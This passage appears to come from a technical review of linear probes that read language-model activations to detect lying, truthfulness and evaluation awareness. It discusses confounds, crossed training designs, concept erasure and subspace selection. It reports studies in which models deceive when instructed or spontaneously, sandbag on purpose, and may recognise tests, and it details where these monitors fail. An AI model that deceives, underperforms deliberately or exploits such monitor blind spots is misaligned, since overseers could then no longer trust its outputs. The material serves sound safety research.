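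Models also behave differently when they are instructed to deceive than when they deceive spontaneously. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an instruction raised the deception rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9% to 88% in one condition, and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 53% to 86%. The spontaneous lies used a narrower range of tactics, with less omission and coercion. This difference may not mean that the two kinds of deception are distinct properties, because the instructed prompts also supplied a deceptive role and worked examples, either of which could explain the extra tactics.

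### Truth directions that differ between tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, probed for whether a model's own answer is correct, which is a different property from honesty but raises the same problem. They trained a linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B activations for each of seven question-answering datasets, covering general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, and most probes transferred poorly. Similar tasks were the exception, such as two general-knowledge datasets whose probe directions had a cosine above 0.7 and whose probes worked on each other's questions.

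"Orthogonal" is too strong a word here, because random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Combining tasks gives stronger evidence. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh, and so did the best weighted combination of the six separate directions. A probe trained on all seven did almost as well as the probes trained on individual datasets. One weighted sum can therefore work for several known tasks and still fail on a new one.

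This pattern would appear if the probes were detecting separate properties, since recalling a fact and adding numbers can go wrong in different ways. It would also appear if they were detecting one property whose direction changes with the task. Confounds could contribute too, because the researchers could not control which questions the model got right. If the model mostly fails on obscure topics in one dataset and on long problems in another, each probe may learn to recognise one type of difficult question.

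*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* disputes the inference from low cosines. In Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variance in how well they transferred, while a version weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it unsurprisingly tracks transfer closely. The result still shows that two directions can look dissimilar mainly because they differ in dimensions where the activations hardly vary.

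In the same experiments, probes trained on plain true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so poor transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a direction common to both. But the success of a jointly trained probe is also weak evidence that it detects a single property, because a probe can split the training conditions in almost any way when the activations are high-dimensional.

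Negation gives a clearer example of a direction that changes with context. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, while one that stays the same accounted for about 10%. In the middle layers, the stable direction became the stronger of the two, and the probe worked on both kinds of statement.

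One can also describe this failure as a confound. In statements without negation, truth coincides with whether the city and country match, and an early-layer probe may detect only the match. Whether they match is the interaction of truth and negation, so whether the problem is a confound or a changing direction depends on which factors one chooses. Either way, the remedy is to train on statements with and without negation, at a layer where the stable direction is strong enough to read.

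### Regressing out dataset and format in Qwen3-14B

Another way to handle a confound is to subtract its effect from the activations and see whether the probe still works. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) did this for three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The study used 250 questions from each of three datasets: LogiQA for deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from patterns) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

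They then used ridge regression to predict each activation from the question's dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the response. After they subtracted these predictions, a new probe reached about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

This does not follow, because the kind of reasoning and the dataset coincided exactly. Every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC-Challenge and every abductive one from αNLI, so the two labels are identical except for their names. Regressing the activations on the dataset therefore predicts the average activation of each class, and subtracting that prediction leaves all three classes with the same average, apart from a small remainder due to the ridge penalty. Logistic regression then fits best with every weight at zero, which means the probe is guessing.

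The drop to chance would have occurred even if Qwen represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly and the questions had identical formats. It would also have occurred if format were the only difference. So neither the original 100% nor the final 33.5% is evidence about whether the model represents kinds of reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the dataset in the regression may remove genuine signal, and they suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. That would still not show whether the probe detects reasoning. Among questions with four options, a probe separated LogiQA from ARC-Challenge almost perfectly, but it could have used vocabulary, subject matter or reasoning to do so. Removing the number of options could also remove signal about abduction, because the abduction questions, from αNLI, are the only ones with two options.

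Their remaining evidence, which does not depend on the regression, comes from comparing the model's written reasoning with a description of each kind of reasoning. The closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases. This somewhat supports their view that the model reasons in much the same way throughout, but similarity to a short description is a crude measure. A better test, which they also recommend, would use questions that share a format and differ only in the reasoning they need.

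### How much a regression can recover

Let $s$ be the target and $d$ the confound, each +1 in half of the examples and −1 in the rest, with correlation $\rho$. Leaving out noise, the activity is

$$x = s\,u + d\,v$$

Regressing $x$ on $d$ alone gives the coefficient $v + \rho u$, which includes part of the target's effect because $d$ partly predicts $s$. Subtracting the fitted values leaves

$$x - d\,(v + \rho u) = (s - \rho d)\,u$$

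The difference between the averages for $s=+1$ and $s=-1$ is now $2(1-\rho^2)\,u$ instead of $2u$. If $s$ and $d$ agree in 90% of examples, $\rho$ is 0.8 and 36% of the target's effect remains. If they agree in 99%, about 4% remains. If they always agree, as in the Qwen experiment, none of it remains.

Including both variables in the regression avoids this loss, because it estimates $v$ separately. Weighting all combinations of the variables equally, as demixed PCA does, has the same benefit. But the variance of the estimates is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be in a balanced design. If the variables agree in 99% of examples, a thousand examples separate their effects only about as precisely as 40 balanced examples would.

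When $s$ and $d$ always agree, the activity is $s\,(u+v)$. Adding any vector to $u$ and subtracting it from $v$ leaves every activation unchanged, so all such splits fit the data equally well. No decomposition, however sophisticated, can recover two variables that never vary separately. A researcher could estimate $v$ from other data in which they do, for example by measuring how an instruction to deceive changes the activations of honest responses, since the instruction then varies while deception does not.

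Another drawback of subtraction is that a monitor can subtract $d\,v$ from a new transcript's activation only if it has the value of $d$ for that transcript, which a decoder trained on crossed data does not require.

The same limit applies to unmeasured confounds. Cooney and colleagues built a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?". On Gemma 4 31B, the probe had a nearly perfect AUROC in the compliance test and in two similar tests by von Klinski and colleagues, one for how likely the model was to give an answer and one for whether the answer matched a character's beliefs. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers were placed after the same role-playing prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounds to find, and researchers can't deliberately vary them independently of deception until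 they have been identified.

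## Training probes on crossed conditions

Once researchers identify a confound, they can collect examples of every combination of the confound and the target property, then train an ordinary probe on all of them. With a yes-or-no label and one activation per prompt, dPCA fitted to the same examples would give practically the same probe. These experiments are therefore the closest existing tests of demixing for monitors.

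### Evaluation or deployment, benchmark or casual

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than afterwards, so researchers have trained probes to detect this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*. They usually train the probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, so a probe could learn to detect the layout instead.

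In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used a two-by-two dataset to separate context from format in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt was meant either to test the model (evaluation) or to get its help (deployment), and was in either benchmark or casual format. The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The casual evaluation prompts were the first turn of each dialogue in MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chatbot conversations. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems.

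Devbunova trained logistic-regression probes on the activation at each prompt's last token. The ordinary probe learned only from benchmark-format evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts, 1,076 of each, matched for length. Devbunova trained the crossed probe on 80% of the pooled prompts from all four groups and tested it on the rest. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24 of 32.

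| Format and context | Source | Ordinary probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, evaluation | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual, evaluation | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual, deployment | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark, deployment | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

These percentages have main effects, just as a neuron's firing rates do. The format effect is the average of the two benchmark-format groups minus the average of the two casual ones. For the ordinary probe it is

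$$\frac{98.8 + 94.5}{2} - \frac{0.0 + 0.0}{2} = 96.65 \text{ points}$$

and the context effect is

$$\frac{98.8 + 0.0}{2} - \frac{0.0 + 94.5}{2} = 2.15 \text{ points}$$

The crossed probe has a format effect of 2.85 points and a context effect of 95.65 points. If the four groups were equally large, the ordinary probe would classify about 51% of prompts correctly and the crossed probe about 98%.

The results were nearly the same at every layer Devbunova reports, from 8 to 31. The ordinary probe seems to have responded to layout rather than tone, because it classified almost none of the casual requests as evaluations when DeepSeek rewrote them in an academic tone without changing their structure.

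### Corpus as a remaining confound

The crossed probe stopped relying on format, but it may not have learned to tell evaluation from deployment. Every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt did, so the probe could have learned to identify the corpus instead. The Qwen experiment had the same problem, because each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset. DeepSeek's rewriting changed the layout of the ShareGPT requests but was meant to preserve their content, so a probe that detected the topics people bring to chatbots could score well in all four groups.

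The MuTual prompts make this explanation more plausible. Each contains only the first line of a dialogue, without the possible replies that make the item a test, so it may show no sign of an evaluation. The crossed probe still identified every one of them. These prompts were also shorter than the ShareGPT ones, because Devbunova matched length only between the two groups used for the ordinary probe.

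The 80/20 split can't detect the problem because the test prompts come from the same four groups as the training prompts. A random split can also put a ShareGPT request in the training set and its rewritten version, which has the same label, in the test set.

Devbunova tested both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. This comes closest to a test on a new corpus. Both probes classified all 920 prompts as deployment, although they were written for evaluations. The result could mean that the crossed probe had learned to recognize particular corpora, but a bare harmful request may also give a model little reason to think it is being tested. Devbunova concludes that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors.

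A researcher could learn more by training the probe on three groups and testing it on the fourth, such as deployment prompts in benchmark format. The probe would have seen deployment prompts only in casual format, so it could succeed only if some difference between the contexts carries over to benchmark format. This tests cross-condition generalization, but the probe could still be detecting the corpus, because the held-out prompts have ShareGPT content.

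To test for an effect of corpus, the researcher has to hold out corpora. For example, the researcher could train the probe without GSM8K, then test it on GSM8K questions and on requests from a collection of user conversations not used in training. If accuracy stayed high, the probe could not be relying on peculiarities of its training corpora.

A stricter design would put the same questions in both contexts. A student might paste an exam question into a chat window, and a benchmark might reuse real requests. However, identical prompts would produce identical activations, so each prompt needs some cue to its context. The researcher must then decide which cues are legitimate evidence of a test and which are confounds. This is partly a matter of definition, since a multiple-choice layout is reasonable evidence of a test.

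### Other tests of evaluation awareness

Devbunova's labels record where a prompt came from, which may differ from what the model infers about it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked a range of open models to classify the same two-by-two prompts. The best AUROC in 32 runs on these prompts was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but only 0.491 on the crossed prompts. Like the ordinary probe, it tended to classify anything in benchmark format as an evaluation.

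The model could not classify the prompts itself, even though the crossed probe classified nearly all of them from its activations. These results can't show whether the activations contain information about context that the model doesn't use in its answers, or whether the probe relies on corpus differences unrelated to testing.

Nayan and colleagues favour the first because of a separate experiment on questions about whether a model is under its developer's oversight. They trained probes on the original wording and tested them on rewritten versions of held-out questions. The probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, even where rewriting reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. The probes therefore tolerate rewording, but rewording preserves the content, so they could still be recognising the kinds of question in each class. Probe directions taken from separate pairs of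 contrasting prompts reached an AUROC of at most 0.86 on the oversight questions.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) avoids the corpus problem in its training data by building the probe from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The test compares real user requests with questions from MASK, the benchmark that pressures models to lie. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models.

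Corpus and context still coincide in this test, though the probe could not have learned either corpus in training. Choosing the best layer also inflates the result, since AUROC fell below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron 49B, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance afterwards, which looks more like a response to surface features than an inference about being tested.

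Heidari and colleagues also tested the probe within MASK, where the corpus is constant. They compared the probe's score on each prompt with another language model's rating of how strongly the output suggested awareness of being tested. The rank correlation did not exceed 0.19 at any layer, and in four of the six models its peak was below that of random directions. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no awareness, which left little variation for a probe to predict.

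### Truth crossed with negation

Researchers applied the same design to truth before applying it to evaluation awareness. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) investigated why probes trained on true and false statements often fail on statements containing "not". Their analysis amounts to a regression on truth, polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) and their product.

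Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The average activations in the four groups then have the same form as in the earlier example with deception and an instruction:

$$x = t\,u + p\,v + tp\,w$$

Bürger and colleagues call $u$ the general truth direction and $w$ the polarity-sensitive one. As before, the effect of truth depends on polarity: it is $2(u+w)$ for affirmative statements and $2(u-w)$ for negated ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) calculates the directions from these two effects, whose sum is $4u$ and whose difference is $4w$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of $u$ and $w$ that its training data cannot separate.

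Bürger and colleagues turn this into a lie detector by scoring each activation for truth and for polarity. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their method as finding the truth direction with least squares and the polarity direction with logistic regression, then combining the two scores with a final logistic regression. In that version, the least-squares fit regresses the label on the activation, so with balanced data the truth direction is the dPCA decoder without a penalty.

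Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy for the paper's method on simple statements. In more realistic scenarios, where the model generated the lies, the method reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of crossing, because the method also reduces each activation to two numbers before the final classification, which limits how much it can overfit.

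*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recovered a similar structure with a different method. It used affirmative and negated statements about cities, with both correct and incorrect countries in each form, and found three perpendicular directions in Llama 2. One separated true statements from false ones, another separated matching city-country pairs from mismatched ones, and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones.

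The general truth direction overtakes the polarity-sensitive one only in the middle layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the two directions each account for about a third of the truth-related variance at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed. A researcher who probed only a later layer might therefore never notice the need to cross polarity with truth.

The general direction is general only with respect to polarity. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, a reader asked whether it might be a combination of other features that would no longer occur together in, for example, French text. Bürger replied that this was possible, since nobody can test every change in the data, but that the direction had transferred to new topics and new types of statement. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*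 (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) later found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

### Perfect aliasing of truth and compliance

A developer who wants a truth probe will probably train it on responses in which the model behaves as it should. In that data, the true answer is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu (2026) calls this *perfect aliasing* in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and studies it with a simple game.

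The system prompt states that a flag is set to 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters, and which letter stands for which value varies between prompts, so the letter is not confounded with the value it represents. Jayabahu rewarded models for answering this way or instructed them to, then trained probes to read the flag's true value just before the answer.

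On ally trials, a truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer have identical labels, so they are the same probe. On rival trials the labels are opposites. Swapping the positive and negative cases turns any AUROC into one minus itself, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.01 on rival trials therefore predicts the prescribed answer on those trials with an AUROC of 0.99. The table gives the final-layer AUROC for truth on rival trials.

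| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a linear probe could still recover the flag's value perfectly, so the 0.006 does not mean that training taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it.

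In the last row, Mistral had learned to give rivals the same value every time, which is false about half the time. Its ally-trained probe still worked well on rival trials, so a probe can succeed despite perfect aliasing, but the training data can't determine whether it will. In another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two ally-trained probes, each fitted under a different wording of the instructions. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials for one of those wordings, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

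The probe trained on both ally and rival trials needs a separate signal for the flag's value. It can't work by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because truth is the exclusive-or of the two, which no weighted sum can compute. It also isn't the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed, since that would rank rival trials correctly and ally trials backwards.

Mixed training used about 700 examples and ally training about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them at equal size. The number of examples seems unlikely to explain the rise from 0.006 to 1.000, because more ally trials would have left the labels identical. A bigger concern is that the system prompt contains the flag's value, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt.

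In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. The mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 of an instructed Gemma 2 9B and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that it read a computed result. When Jayabahu trained it on two of the four question templates and tested it on the other two, AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 on. Devbunova's study lacks this kind of held-out test. However, all four of Jayabahu's templates require the same comparison.

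The mixed probes failed when the task changed more, from stated values in training to inferred ones in testing. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the rewarded Gemma model, while probes trained on the inferred task reached 1.000. Training on both allies and rivals separated truth from the prescribed answer but did not produce a direction that worked for both stated and inferred values.

### A lie detector trained against compliance

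The lie-detector study by von Klinski and colleagues applies the same remedy to text more natural than the game. Each of its three tests separates truth from a different confound. One is the compliance test described earlier. The likelihood test shows the model 16 rounds of a quiz that mostly rewards wrong answers, after which the false answer to the next question is always more probable than the true one. The persona-belief test tells the model to play a character, such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.

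They also collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a British wizard. They scored these responses first after their original prompts, and then with both true and false answers placed after the same persona prompt, as described earlier.

They train their own probe on short statements about city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols, in three equally weighted formats. The first two are Bürger and colleagues' affirmative and negated statements, presented as the model's reply to a request for a fact. The third is *forced-opposite questions*. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies, with "Yes" labeled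 honest because it is correct.

In the first two formats, a true statement complies with the request and a false one doesn't. In the third, forced-opposite format, a false answer complies and a true one doesn't. Truth and compliance therefore agree in two thirds of the examples, so their correlation is 1/3. The design is crossed but unbalanced, and a probe that relied on compliance alone would misclassify every forced-opposite question.

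The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. The second row is a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements without the forced-opposite questions.

| Probe | Persona responses, original prompts | Persona prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Without them | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
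| Goldowsky-Dill, instruction pair | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Cooney, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |

The first two rows are the best evidence so far that crossing helps a lie detector. The two probes share an architecture, a token position and most of their training data. The new probe was also trained on an extra topic, chemical symbols, but a version trained without it did equally well, so the gain probably comes from the forced-opposite questions.

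Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the compliance result is unsurprising, because they designed the training set to produce it. The other gains are more informative. Nothing in the training data separates truth from a character's beliefs, yet AUROC on the test of that distinction rose from 0.791 to 1.000. The persona responses also look very different from statements about Spanish vocabulary.

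On Gemma 3 27B, the probe from Cundy and Gleave did better than the new probe when both answers followed the persona's prompt, with an AUROC of 0.934 against 0.900. But in all three models, the new probe was the only one that stayed at or above 0.900 on the persona responses in both versions of the test. These AUROCs don't show how many lies a monitor would catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

Crossing also doesn't determine which responses should count as lies. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it is playing a flat-earther at the user's request. They chose this definition because a false statement can harm users whatever the reason for it. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, counted alarms on sarcasm and "wrong answers only" games as mistakes. A probe trained on forced-opposite questions learns to label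 requested wrong answers as deceptive, so it would presumably flag those games too.

### What crossing costs

Some combinations are rare because models seldom produce them. Suppose a researcher pairs honest and deceptive instructions equally and labels each response by whether the model lied. On questions where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, the instruction and the lie agree in a proportion of cases given by

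$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

where each $d$ is the rate of lying under that instruction. In Jayabahu's game, an instructed Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so $\gamma$ was 0.785. Gemma 2 9B obeyed both instructions perfectly, so $\gamma$ was 1 and no cases were left in which to separate the variables.

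Only the disagreements can show which variable a probe detects. To expect 25 of them, a researcher needs 100 responses if $\gamma$ is 0.75, 500 if it is 0.95 and 2,500 if it is 0.99. Jayabahu describes this as a minimum for attempting the comparison, and it does not guarantee balanced classes or a precise estimate. More obedient models produce fewer disagreements, so researchers need more responses from them.

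Training a model to produce the missing cases is also difficult. Under Jayabahu's original reward scheme, only one of four model families learned to lie to rivals while staying honest with allies. Two others learned to give rivals the same answer every time, and the fourth learned to lie to everyone. A developer whose deployed model has not yet been caught deceiving anyone may have no labelled examples of natural deception to include.

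Researchers can fill a rare cell with artificial examples, but these may introduce new confounds. When DeepSeek rewrote ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions, it sometimes filled in an answer. Devbunova's ordinary probe classified only 55–70% of the rewritten prompts as evaluations with those answers included, compared with 94–95% without them. Devbunova also used only requests that could sensibly become benchmark questions, which made the sample less typical of what users ask.

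Inserting answers that the model did not generate raises a similar concern about realism, and von Klinski and colleagues partly tested it. They placed both the true and the false persona responses after the ordinary assistant's prompt. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.819 after this prompt, compared with 0.438 after the persona's prompt, and Cooney's probe had 0.991 compared with 0.328. Inserted text alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. However, likelihood and compliance favour the true answer after the assistant's prompt, so these confounds could be helping the probes there.

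Unidentified confounds are harder to deal with. Assigning an instruction at random breaks its association with everything else in the prompt, including factors nobody has thought of, but researchers can't randomly assign whether a model deceives.

Fiction may be one such factor for the new lie detector. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC for the wizard persona was only 0.693 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. In all three models, its lowest score was for a fictional persona. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may entangle facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts about the real one. Their training statements cover cities, vocabulary and chemical symbols, and none are false in reality but true in a story.

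## Restricting probes to selected subspaces

When a developer has only a confounded dataset and can't collect the missing combinations, they can still restrict the probe to a few directions in activation space or prevent it from using others. The training labels don't show which directions to choose, because the confound separates the two classes as well as the target does. The developer needs another source of information, such as a second dataset or a description of the examples that score high along a direction.

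### Three operations on activations

*Principal-component selection* starts with ordinary PCA on the training activations, which gives perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in order of variance. The researcher picks a subset $S$, makes its directions the columns of a matrix $U_S$, and trains the probe on the activation's coordinates along them:

$$z = U_S^\top (a - \bar a), \qquad s(a) = \theta \cdot z + b$$

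This is still a linear probe on the full activation, with weights $U_S\theta$. The restriction only rules out weight vectors outside the chosen subspace.

*Concept erasure* removes a nuisance variable, such as an instruction, so that no linear probe can recover it from the data. For a two-valued nuisance, let $\delta$ be the difference between its two class averages. The simplest eraser deletes the part of each activation that lies along $\delta$. Belrose and colleagues introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) in 2023 to reach the same goal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give its general formula. For a two-valued nuisance and centred activations with covariance $\Sigma$, it reduces to

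$$a' = a - \delta\,\frac{w\cdot a}{w\cdot\delta}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

LEACE estimates the nuisance from the activation using a decoder axis, $w$, and subtracts the estimate along the encoder axis, $\delta$. A monitor can therefore apply it to a new transcript without knowing the nuisance label.

The third operation, *subtracting a shared component*, applies when a researcher has one vector $v_k$ for each of $K$ properties or characters:

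$$\tilde v_k = v_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} v_j$$

This removes whatever all the vectors have in common, but it also mixes them slightly. Suppose each of six vectors is the sum of a shared part and its own part, and the six own parts are perpendicular to each other and equally long. Each vector then keeps five sixths of its own part and has one sixth of every other vector's own part subtracted from it.

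### What erasure removes along with the nuisance

In the two-unit example, deception moves the activity along $(2,1)$ and an instruction moves it along $(1,3)$. If the two always coincide, the training data contain only $(3,4)$ and $(-3,-4)$. Suppose a second dataset has honest responses with and without the instruction, so that the difference between them gives the direction $(1,3)$. Removing the component along $(1,3)$ turns the training activities into $(1.5,-0.5)$ and $(-1.5,0.5)$, and a probe fitted to these correctly classifies all four combinations of deception and instruction.

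Erasure can correct even a perfect confound if the nuisance direction comes from data in which only the nuisance varies. The instruction must also have the same effect on honest and deceptive responses. Otherwise, erasure leaves part of that effect in the activations.

Estimating the nuisance direction from the confounded data is much riskier. With perfect confounding, $\delta$ lies along $(3,4)$, and erasing it leaves nothing. With partial confounding, LEACE has the same effect on noiseless activity as regressing out the instruction alone. If deception and the instruction agree in 90% of cases, only a fifth of the deception signal remains in those cases, and a little noise would hide it.

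The target also loses signal if its direction overlaps with the nuisance direction, even when the researcher has estimated the nuisance direction correctly. A probe that ignores the nuisance completely can use only the part of the target's effect that is perpendicular to the nuisance direction. That part is the full effect when the two directions are 90 degrees apart, 71% of it at 45 degrees and 17% at 10 degrees.

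Holstege and colleagues propose SPLICE, an eraser that preserves the covariance between the activations and a wanted label. It can't restore information that erasure has destroyed. They prove that a linear probe refitted without a regularization penalty makes the same predictions after any eraser that removes the same directions. The choice between SPLICE, LEACE and simple projection therefore matters only if the probe has a penalty, as most monitors do, or isn't refitted.

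Linear erasure also does not protect a nonlinear monitor, because nonlinear predictors can still recover the erased variable (*Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, 2025).

Erasure can make probes generalize worse without lowering their accuracy on held-out data from the same dataset. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used LEACE to erase one type of truth, such as truth within fiction, from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, then retrained probs on the other types. These probes remained perfect on their own type but failed to transfer to some of the others, so generalization had depended on the erased directions.

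### Choosing principal components for a deception probe

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether a better choice of components would help a deception probe on data unlike its training set. They trained logistic-regression probes on 231 role-playing responses, 172 of them deceptive, using layer-15 activations from Llama 3.1 8B averaged over each response. One test set contained reports in which a simulated trader admits or hides using inside information. Another contained cases of *sandbagging*, in which the model deliberately underperforms when instructed to. The table gives AUROCs.

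| Directions available to the probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components picked with test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components picked from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

On a third test set, in which the trader has to confirm or deny the earlier misconduct, the unrestricted probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

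All the selections came from the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. These components contained enough information to classify the test sets, since probes trained within them on each test set's own labels had AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950. The unrestricted probe had learned a direction that didn't generalize to the test sets.

Yoo and Skapars used labels to pick components, starting from an empty set and adding one at a time. At each step, they fitted every candidate probe to the role-playing data but kept the component that most improved AUROC on the test set. They stopped when the gain fell below 0.001. The search selected about 15 components for the trading reports and 14 for sandbagging. They searched on four fifths of a test set and scored the result on the remaining fifth, which guards against inflating the score with components that helped only by chance.

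They still treat these figures as an upper bound, because the search used labelled deception from the same kind of data the probe was supposed to generalize to. A developer with such labels could train on them directly. The result shows that a good subset exists, but not how to find it in advance.

Variance did not identify the useful components. Probes on the highest-variance components did far worse on both the reports and sandbagging than probes on the same number of components chosen by the search. A component's variance measures how much role-playing responses differ along it for any reason, including topic and style.

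The weights of a probe trained on role-playing were no better a guide to which components to choose. They measure how well a component separates the training classes, which it can do by tracking a cue specific to role-playing instead of deception. Of the 15 components with the largest weights, the search chose only one for the trading reports and only one for sandbagging.

Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the test set worked for the trading reports, but on sandbagging it gave an AUROC below chance. This can happen if a component separates the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions. Such a component gets a large weight in both probes, but the sign learned from role-playing is wrong for sandbagging.

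To select components without test labels, Yoo and Skapars had GPT-5-mini read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-playing examples for each component. It described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One of these contrasted denial and deflection with giving details, and another picked up hedged, public-relations wording.

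These 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the unrestricted probe and the label-picked components on the trading reports, and 25% on sandbagging. They also did better than the 81 unselected components and the 19 with the most variance. Yoo and Skapars did not compare them with random sets of 19, so some of the gain may come from leaving out a few dominant components rather than from the descriptions. The ratings also missed some useful components, such as one that contrasted medical leave with project updates. GPT-5-mini rated it 3, but the search had chosen it for both test sets. The experiment used one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not report its detection rates at a fixed threshold.

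### Persona coordinates

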